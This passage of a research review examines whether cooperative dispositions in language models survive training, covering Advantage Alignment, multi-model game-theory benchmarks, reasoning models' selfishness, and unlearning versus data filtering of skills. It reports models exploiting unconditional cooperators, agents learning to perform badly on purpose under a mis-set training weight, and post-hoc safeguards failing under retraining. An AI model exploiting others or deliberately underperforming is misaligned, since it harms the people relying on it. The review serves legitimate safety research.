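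A model that adapts to its opponent can also score very poorly. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one Gemma model as a "shaper", which updated its parameters only after observing several of its opponent's updates. The shaper cooperated often at first and then gradually less, while the opponent went on cooperating. By the end, the shaper scored 3.96 points per round and its opponent 0.10. The researchers then changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest score. The shaper now led its opponent, which was still learning from its own score, to cooperate, and the opponent scored 2.86. The other players therefore strongly affect whether self-interested training produces a defector, a victim or a cooperator.

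### Advantage Alignment

Foerster and colleagues addressed this by having each agent take into account how its behaviour would affect the other agent's next learning step. Their method requires too much computation for language models, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a method that needs less computation, and Piche and colleagues adapted it for language models.

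Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage used in ordinary training with:

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

- **A¹ₜ** is the agent's own advantage in the current round t, as in ordinary training.
- **A²ₜ** is the opponent's advantage in the current round, or how much better than usual things turned out for the opponent.
- **The sum in brackets** adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds and gives recent rounds more weight. It is positive if the game has been going well for the agent.
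- **γ** is the discount factor.
- **β** sets the strength of the added term. If β is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

The derivation assumes that the opponent tries to maximise its own score and is more likely to choose moves that it expects to pay well. The agent can then influence the opponent through what it does afterwards. If the opponent has just made a move that helped the agent, the agent would like that move to have been worth making, so it should now do something that benefits the opponent. If the opponent's move hurt the agent, the agent should make it regret the move. The added term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the opponent's present one, and so has this effect on the current move:

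| | Move is good for the opponent | Move is bad for the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier rounds went well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Earlier rounds went badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

This is conditional cooperation, as an invented example shows. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for the opponent, and there has been one earlier round. If that round had an advantage of +2 for the agent, the formula gives −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, and training makes cooperation more likely. If it had an advantage of −2, the result is −3.43, and training makes cooperation less likely. Ordinary training would use −1 in both cases.

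The agent is still rewarded only for its own score. The opponent's score matters only because it helps the agent influence the opponent, so the agent doesn't become an altruist. Training requires access to both players' scores, but the finished agent plays without seeing the other player's private information.

### How the trained agents played

Piche and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with this method. It played half its games against a copy of itself and half against an older version. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with an opponent that always cooperated. Against an opponent that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected.

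To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. The table shows average points per round when the trained agents played each other, over three runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without older versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
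| Without comparing games that share starting conditions | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the added term accounts for almost all of the difference between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Each of the other two parts made a large difference in one game. Practice against older versions was essential in Split No-Comm, but without the added term it did not prevent greedy play in any game.

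The agents were less cooperative in the two bargaining games. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 points with each other in the main experiment, less than the 49.9 of unconditional cooperators. They gave up little to greedy agents, earning 26.2 points to the greedy agents' 30.0. But they took more than their share from unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split and 134 to 102.7 in Split No-Comm. An agent trained to respond to incentives has little reason to share fairly with an opponent that never retaliates.

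Telling the untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the strategy takes one line to state. It did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, even though the researchers explained what cooperating and defecting meant there.

The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs were unstable and settled into greedy play. In those runs, the probabilities used in training drifted away from those the model used when playing, and the model often stopped following the required answer format. When the researchers tried the method on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. They had kept the settings they used for Qwen, so better tuning might have helped. So far, though, the positive results come from a single model family and from two-player games.

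The weight on the added term, β, also has to be tuned carefully. Agents become greedy if it is too low, and if it is too high they can learn to do badly on purpose, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term has no effect on agents that are already at an equilibrium, such as mutual defection. The method can therefore steer agents towards cooperation while they are still learning, but it does not move them out of mutual defection once they have settled there.

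### A learning opponent is not the same as retraining

Piche and colleagues ran one experiment that looks like a test of durability. They froze the parameters of agents trained with Advantage Alignment, then trained new agents against them with the ordinary self-interested method. The new agents were free to find a weakness, as the earlier agent had in GPT-OSS-120B, but they learned to cooperate because that earned them the most against an opponent that punished greed.

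This is good evidence that the agents are hard to exploit. But only their opponents were learning, so it doesn't show whether the agents' cooperative disposition would survive further training, such as fine-tuning by a developer, which changes the model itself.

Even so, there is some reason to expect conditional cooperation to last. If a conditional cooperator kept training on its own score against frozen conditional cooperators, defecting would lower that score. The new agents learned to cooperate under these same conditions, so an agent that already cooperates should have little reason to stop. An unconditional cooperator lacks this protection, because a selfish reward favours defecting against any opponent that doesn't punish defection.

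Cooperation fares worse when both agents keep learning. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes simple agents that could inspect each other's strategies and started close to perfect conditional cooperation, but became more forgiving of defection with further learning. This is probably because agents that nearly always cooperate have few chances to practise punishing defection. Forgiveness does no harm among cooperators, but it makes an agent easier to exploit. Weis and colleagues also saw pairs of agents move towards cooperation and then, in some runs, collapse into mutual defection as training continued.

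Other kinds of retraining would remove the incentive to cooperate. Single-round games have no later round in which to punish a defector. Unconditional cooperators don't punish greed, and the Qwen agents already took advantage of them. Training on an unrelated task, such as programming, would neither reward nor penalise cooperation, so the game theory gives no prediction.

A researcher could find out more by taking the finished cooperative agents from Piche and colleagues, setting β to zero and continuing to train all of them. Piche and colleagues tried β = 0 only from the start of training, before the agents had learned to cooperate. The experiment would be easy to run, because they have released their code and a training run in the prisoner's dilemma takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

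## Do cooperation and strategic competence hold steady from one model to the next?

In the tests published so far, cooperation varies much more between models than strategic competence does. It has risen in some product lines, fallen in others and stayed level in a few. Most users see these changes when a developer replaces a model with a new one. A drop doesn't prove that a disposition faded, because the newer model may never have had it.

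### Comparing 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds. The models could see all earlier moves and knew which round was the last. Random letters stood for the moves.

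Other games measured strategic competence. In the beauty contest, for example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random, for an average of 50, should pick 33. A player who expects the others to reason that far should pick 22, and so on down to 0. The score for strategic depth combines results from games like this one.

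| | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (share of moves) | 1.5% | 71.5% | about 0.5 |
| Coordination (share of rounds with matching choices) | 62% | 85% | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth (score from 0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The least cooperative model was OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and the most cooperative was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that models are similarly competent because they all learn similar mathematics and logic in pretraining, while cooperation depends on how each developer does post-training. This is plausible, but a comparison of finished models can't establish the cause.

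The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical model is from the average) divided by the average, so it depends on whether we count cooperation or defection. Cooperation rates average 39% with a standard deviation of about 20 points, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. Defection rates have the same standard deviation but average 61%, which gives 0.33 for the same behaviour.

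It's safer to compare the standard deviations directly. From Affonso's figures, they work out to about 4 or 5 points for coordination and between 6 and 10 for strategic depth. Cooperation therefore still varies at least twice as much as either, but this gap is smaller than the 48-fold difference between the most and least cooperative models. That difference is so large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's cooperation is close to zero.

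Coordination is also a weak measure of skill. One of the six coordination games is matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to match and the other doesn't, so two skilled players match only half the time. In another, the stag hunt, two players match if they both choose the safe option, even though they would both earn more by choosing the risky one. The score also depends as much on the opponent as on the model. Strategic depth is the better measure to compare, and it varied more between models.

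Risk-taking varied less across models than cooperation did. On a scale from 0 to 1, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 for risk-taking. Affonso attributes this to training that discourages extreme outputs. If so, a disposition can be nearly as uniform as a skill when all developers train for it.

### From one generation to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI comparison begins with a Mini model and ends with a Nano model, which is a smaller size. Sorting the models by product line gives a more mixed picture:

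| Product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
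| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative. Its full-size models became less cooperative and then largely recovered. One of Google's two model lines became more cooperative and the other less. Anthropic's larger models barely changed.

Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played both each other and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, larger models played only the fixed strategies, and only once in each game. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50%. A cooperative model prompts some of its opponents' cooperation, but easier opponents may explain some of the 32-point gap between the two models. Each line in the table above compares only models tested in the same way.

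We can't tell from these figures why GPT-5 Mini cooperates so little. It may have been cooperative at some point in training and lost the disposition later, which would be erosion, or its training may never have encouraged cooperation, which would not. Affonso traced only cooperation across generations, so we don't know whether strategic competence held steady over the same releases.

Other tests of newer models are more encouraging. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared four newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

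### How models treat defectors and the last round

Affonso recorded what each model did after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected, to distinguish a loss of cooperation from stricter treatment of defectors.

| | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
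| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

GPT-4.1 Mini returned cooperation almost as often as GPT-4o Mini but cooperated with defectors much less often, so much of the drop in its average cooperation comes from stricter conditional cooperation. The drop to GPT-5 Mini is different because that model seldom cooperated with anyone. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more with defectors than with cooperators, which is neither a good strategy nor a recognisable form of cooperation.

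The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma also shows whether players cooperate when defection can no longer be punished. People typically do so 10% to 20% of the time.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
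| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round 9, but Gemini then defected in every game. Gemini seems to have cooperated earlier to get cooperation in return, so its cooperation may be better evidence of strategic skill than of a cooperative disposition. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

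One way to find out would be to compare the models' last-round choices in the prisoner's dilemma with their play in the centipede game, which Affonso also included. In the centipede game, two players alternate, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. Reasoning backwards from the end favours taking at once. A model that takes at once but still cooperates in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma probably has a cooperative disposition.

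The two Sonnet models' overall cooperation rates differ by only 2 points, but the newer model cooperated almost twice as often in the last round.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing stages of a single model's training gets closer to the question of erosion. In *Coopshift*, their comparison of seven model families, Liu and colleagues also tested whether post-training strengthens the decline in cooperation that comes with a longer visible history. They increased the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 and measured the change in cooperation, averaged over six games:

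| Training stage | Change in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | −1.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −8.1 points |
| Preference or reward training | −10.9 points |

Cooperation declined in all seven families at both later stages. The effect grew after supervised fine-tuning in six of them, but with so few families, the 95% confidence interval for the average increase barely excludes zero. The further increase after preference or reward training could be due to chance.

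Whether post-training weakened a cooperative disposition depends on how the pretrained models behaved. The results for each family suggest that they weren't choosing at random, although their flat average of about 54% in the three-player prisoner's dilemma looks like random choice. The last column below gives the pretrained model's average claim in the traveller's dilemma, where claims range from 0 to 100 and a high claim is the cooperative choice.

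| Family | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training | Pretrained claim, traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 10% | 5% | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96% | 9% | 4% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | 89% | 14% | 6% | 27 |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% | 27% | 15% | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 42% | 31% | 35% | 37 |
| OLMo 3 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 86 |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 1% | 4% | 3% | 58 |

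Only Mistral and InternLM2 were near 50%. The first three models cooperated nearly every time but made low claims in the traveller's dilemma. SmolLM2 shows this most clearly. It cooperated at least about 99% of the time in all five games where the players have identical roles and two options, but claimed almost the minimum in the traveller's dilemma. A model that always picked the first option would behave this way if the prompts listed cooperation and the lowest claim first. Whatever the cause, this behavior looks more like a fixed habit than a wish to cooperate.

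The pretrained OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models adapted their behavior to the game. OLMo 3 volunteered to provide a shared benefit 83% of the time when volunteering cost an eighth of what each player gained, but only 30% of the time when it cost seven eighths. Qwen3 almost never cooperated in the three-player prisoner's dilemma but nearly always joined a group project that rewarded participants if enough others joined.

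The flat average therefore combines fixed habits, near-random choice and two models whose choices partly reflected the incentives. SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama account for about 90% of the average fall in cooperation after supervised fine-tuning in this game. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 almost never cooperated before it. In the public goods game, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3's cooperation from 16% to 53% and lowered OLMo 3's from 10% to 7%. Most of the fall is therefore poor evidence that training weakened a cooperative disposition.

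The post-trained models' stronger reaction to history may partly reflect greater skill, because a model that ignores the game can't respond to defection. These models also responded more to payoffs. In the public goods game, when the return on each contributed coin fell from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation dropped by about 3 points in the pretrained models and 10 in the post-trained ones.

But the models did not use history very strategically. Liu and colleagues told them that a round of the public goods game was the last, so keeping the money would pay more regardless of what had happened before. Showing them records of past rounds still reduced their contributions, by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and 12 after preference or reward training. This looks more like a learned reaction to other players' behaviour than a calculation about the future. However, the effect varied greatly between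 model families, and removing the records also shortened the prompt, which could have affected the results.

### One model through seven stages

Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-Cascade at seven training stages. Their results come close to the missing durability test, because the model became more cooperative at one stage and was then trained on unrelated tasks. The last column shows how much cooperation fell, over five of the six games, as payoffs became less favourable to cooperating.

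| Latest stage of training | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, 40 rounds visible | Fall as payoffs worsen, 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60.9% | 54.5% | 5.3 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.4% | 45.8% | 12.1 points |
| Human preferences | 58.6% | 38.7% | 12.6 points |
| Following instructions | 67.6% | 55.9% | 0.8 points |
| Mathematics | 69.1% | 57.5% | 6.8 points |
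| Programming | 63.1% | 55.5% | 12.6 points |
| Software repair | 64.7% | 54.3% | 12.8 points |

With 40 rounds visible, training to follow instructions raised cooperation by 17 points. By the retention formula, about 90% of this gain remained after three rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. With only 2 rounds visible, about two thirds of the gain remained.

The model's sensitivity to payoffs nearly vanished during instruction training and returned during the later stages, although these estimates varied a lot between runs. If we count this sensitivity as part of strategic skill, the skill was less stable than cooperation here, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

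This evidence comes from only one family of models, with about eight billion parameters, and its developer, NVIDIA, was not trying to make them cooperate. The gain might reflect a change in how the model interprets game instructions. Still, ordinary further training on unrelated tasks did not eliminate the gain.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics and programming, and two 2025 studies suggested that it also makes them more selfish. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play one round of a four-player public goods game, 100 times each. They compared models from four developers with their reasoning counterparts:

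| | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

The gap was smallest for Claude, where the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model. Differences in training may therefore explain much of the gap between pairs of models such as GPT-4o and o1. But reasoning can matter by itself. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% without any change to its parameters. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to ensure its self-interest, which may have biased the result.

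Defecting could be better play in a single round, but over ten rounds it lowered a group's earnings. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer public goods game in which seven copies of a model could join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Each player had 20 tokens per round. Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. But one reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, averaging 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, in which contributions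 swung widely and earnings were poor.

Affonso found little sign that reasoning reduces cooperation in repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 28.5% without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. Reasoning raised strategic depth in all three comparisons, so models can become better strategists without cooperating much less.

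The gap between reasoning and ordinary models has since closed in single-round games. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defect, whether or not they reason first, unless the rules give them a reason to cooperate, such as a binding contract. Only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) confirms this for the single-round prisoner's dilemma, but shows how easily the behaviour changes. When nine models were told how similar their opponent was to them, six went from always defecting to always cooperating as the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%. Cooperating makes sense if the opponent really will make the same choice, since mutual cooperation leaves both players better off than mutual defection. However, Tewolde notes that arbitrary similarity scores worked about as well as meaningful ones.

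Recent reasoning models also cooperate readily in repeated games if their partner does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes tests of Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, with ten runs per model in each condition. On average, the models cooperated 91% of the time with partners who played generously and 18% with partners who played an extortionate strategy. Single-round tests cannot detect this conditional cooperation.

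Some of the more cooperative models are also less selective about when they cooperate. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several open models kept cooperating whether they had the same partner throughout or a series of new ones, while people behaved differently in the two cases. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, when not asked to reason, contributed to the public good almost 100% of the time, regardless of how much history it saw.

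The same Llama model contributed 94% of its tokens to the public good in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment but cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72% of its tokens in that experiment, but cooperated 31% of the time in Affonso's games and 23% in Li and Shirado's. These differences between tests of the same model are as large as most differences between generations. A developer therefore has to run the old and new models through the same games, with the same prompts and opponents, to find out whether a disposition carried over.

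## How hard is it to remove a skill?

Fine-tuning can stop a language model from using a skill, but the skill often returns after a little more training. The skill stays absent longer when developers leave the relevant material out of training from the start. Almost all the evidence concerns factual knowledge, programming and mathematics, so it bears only indirectly on strategic skills such as negotiation.

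### Hiding a skill or deleting it

When a model stops doing something after fine-tuning, it may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but not use it. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) distinguished them by training the model again. If the model still has the ability, it should resume the behavior faster than a model that never had the ability would learn it.

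Researchers pretrained small networks to perform simple tasks on strings of letters, such as counting how often the letter *a* occurred. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. After this fine-tuning, some of the networks did badly at counting *a*, as though they had forgotten how.

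Retraining suggested that the networks hadn't lost the ability to count *a*. Those that had often counted *b* during pretraining became good at counting *a* again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had seldom counted *b* took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with a higher learning rate, which makes each step change the parameters more.

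Jain and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could usually still recover the number of *a*'s from a fine-tuned network's internal activity. In networks fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the networks better at counting *a*'s and worse at counting *b*'s. They concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an existing ability and leaves the ability in place.

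They repeated the test with small language models that wrote children's stories. These models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop. They then retrained the models to write twists again, alongside a model whose pretraining stories had contained none. Two of the six fine-tuned models had stopped writing twists as completely as the model that had never seen any, so they give the clearest comparison:

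| Retraining steps | Fine-tuned model A | Fine-tuned model B | Never saw twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models had a clear lead after 300 steps, and the other model caught up by 3,000. The smaller differences may be noise. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories.

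These models were tiny by today's standards. The result also depended on the learning rate, because higher rates changed the underlying abilities more. The experiment shows that a skill can survive after it disappears from a model's behaviour, but not that it always does.

### Machine unlearning

Later work tested much larger models, often using machine unlearning, which is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Even fine-tuning on harmless material can bring the knowledge back.

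In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured how much unlearning lowers a model's accuracy and how much retraining restores it. In one experiment, they had Yi-6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. A single round of unlearning lowered its accuracy on this material from 78.9% to as little as 58.2%, depending on the method and settings. Brief retraining typically raised it to about 77%. The harshest method also lowered accuracy by up to 16 points on material the model was supposed to keep.

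The researchers then carried out 100 removal requests in a row, as a company might if people kept asking it to delete their data. The table shows the results for one common method at three strengths. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the material to be removed and 65.5% on the material to be kept.

| Strength of unlearning | Removed material, after unlearning | Kept material, after unlearning | Removed material, after retraining | Kept material, after retraining |
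|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| Medium | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| High | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

At low and medium strength, the model seemed to have lost almost all of the skill, but nearly all of it came back, so retention of the removal was about zero. At high strength the removal lasted, but it also destroyed the model's other abilities. Gentler methods spared those abilities but often removed very little of the skill. Xu and colleagues found one case in which targeted removal seemed permanent, an outcome they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

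Some of the recovery may have been new learning, because these experiments retrained the models on the removed material itself, and in several cases accuracy rose above its original level. But unlearning had changed the models' internal activity only a little in the cases where accuracy recovered and a great deal where it didn't, which supports the view that the milder unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

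Other studies found the same trade-off. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models. The methods tended either to damage general performance or to leave knowledge that could be recovered, often without changing the model's parameters. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that two standard methods could remove sensitive information from a reasoning model's final answers but left it in the written reasoning. Both methods also significantly lowered scores on difficult mathematics and science tests.

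Most of this work targets facts or particular texts, but two groups tried to remove whole skills. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, targeted mathematics, Python programming and comprehension of particular languages. In most cases, their better method lowered the score on the chosen skill by more than 80% (for example, from 50 to below 10) and scores on other skills by less than 10%. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes a method that cut a model's score on a programming test to zero while preserving its ability to solve mathematics problems.

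So it is possible to suppress one skill without much immediate harm to others. However, these scores come from tests run straight after removal, which can be misleading, as they were for the counting networks and Yi-6B. Li and colleagues' methods don't involve any training, and the better one makes the model abstain when a question calls for the unwanted skill, so the skill itself is probably still there.

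### Leaving material out of training

Developers can filter the training data so that a model never learns a skill and has nothing to recover, but they have to decide what to exclude before they train it.

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models, they removed whole documents about medicine. For others, they hid only the medical tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the rest of each document.

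Models trained with medical documents removed or medical tokens hidden scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine, though those trained with token filtering did slightly worse in biology. Hiding tokens was far more thorough than removing documents. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

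Rathi and Radford then retrained the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading unlearning method. This resembles Jain and colleagues' test, with the filtered models as the ones that never had the ability. At the largest size, the unlearned model needed a thirteenth as much medical text as the model trained with hidden tokens. It started with worse predictions than the filtered models but improved almost immediately, as one would expect if unlearning had hidden the knowledge.

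The advantage over document filtering was much smaller. The unlearned model needed about two thirds as much text as the model trained without medical documents, presumably because documents about other subjects still contained some medical material. Filtering therefore has to be thorough to do much better than unlearning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out of the pretraining data any biology text that could help somebody make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas safeguards added after pretraining have typically failed within a few hundred steps.

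The difference was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models learned nothing more about the missing topic, while a strong safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working. The filtered models could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt, so an agent that can search the web might find the information and use it.

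Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, it may be easier to keep facts out of a model than to keep out a bad disposition. One might expect the opposite from the claim that dispositions are fragile, but that claim concerns dispositions that developers train on purpose.

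Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, recently tried filtering in a very large open-weight model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
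| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 47.7 points with the removal and would have raised it by 57.2 points without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

The timing of the removal may explain some of this. K3.1 Pro is the existing K3 model with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The removal therefore seems to have affected only the added training, leaving available whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, adds that Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills. Finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same abilities as writing or repairing a program, so improving the model's coding probably improved its hacking too.

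Much of medicine consists of facts that a model can learn only from medical text, but hacking is partly an application of a broader skill. A developer who wants to keep that broader skill will find it hard to remove hacking.

### Losing skills by accident

Models can also lose skills that nobody meant to remove. In catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have studied since the late 1980s, a network loses old abilities while learning new ones. This happens because the new training changes parameters that the old abilities depend on, and nothing in the new examples rewards preserving those abilities.

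Skills may not persist as reliably as the unlearning results suggest. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, strong unlearning ruined Yi-6B's accuracy on everything they measured, and retraining could not restore it. Training for cooperation can do similar damage, as when Piche and colleagues' Olmo3 runs broke down.

How much a model forgets depends on how developers train it. Several choices usually reduce the loss:

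- **Smaller changes.** A low learning rate alters existing abilities less, as the counting networks showed. Low-rank adaptation also tends to cause less forgetting, but the model may learn less.
- **A penalty for drifting from the original model.** Tennant and colleagues used one when they trained Gemma.
- **Old examples.** Mixing some earlier training material into the new data gives the model practice in what it already knows.
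- **The model's own outputs.** Reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own answers, tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on examples from elsewhere.

Fine-tuning a model on another model's outputs can lower its capability, perhaps because it learns to imitate a way of working that doesn't suit it. But the cooperative Mistral-7B in *The Memory Curse* learned from other models' reasoning with little change in its general abilities, although heavier training might have done more harm. Imitating a stronger model can also teach new skills.

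Accidental loss of a skill may be as superficial as deliberate removal. The counting networks appeared to forget how to count *a* during ordinary fine-tuning on another task, but recovered quickly. A developer who sees a score fall after fine-tuning therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the skill is gone. The score can fall after one round of training and rise after the next even if the skill itself has changed little.

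### Has anyone tried to remove a strategic skill?

None of these experiments involved trying to remove negotiation, persuasion or the ability to predict an opponent. Other researchers may have tried, but research on unlearning mostly concerns private data, copyrighted text and dangerous scientific knowledge. The claim that strategic skills persist is therefore an inference from results for other skills.

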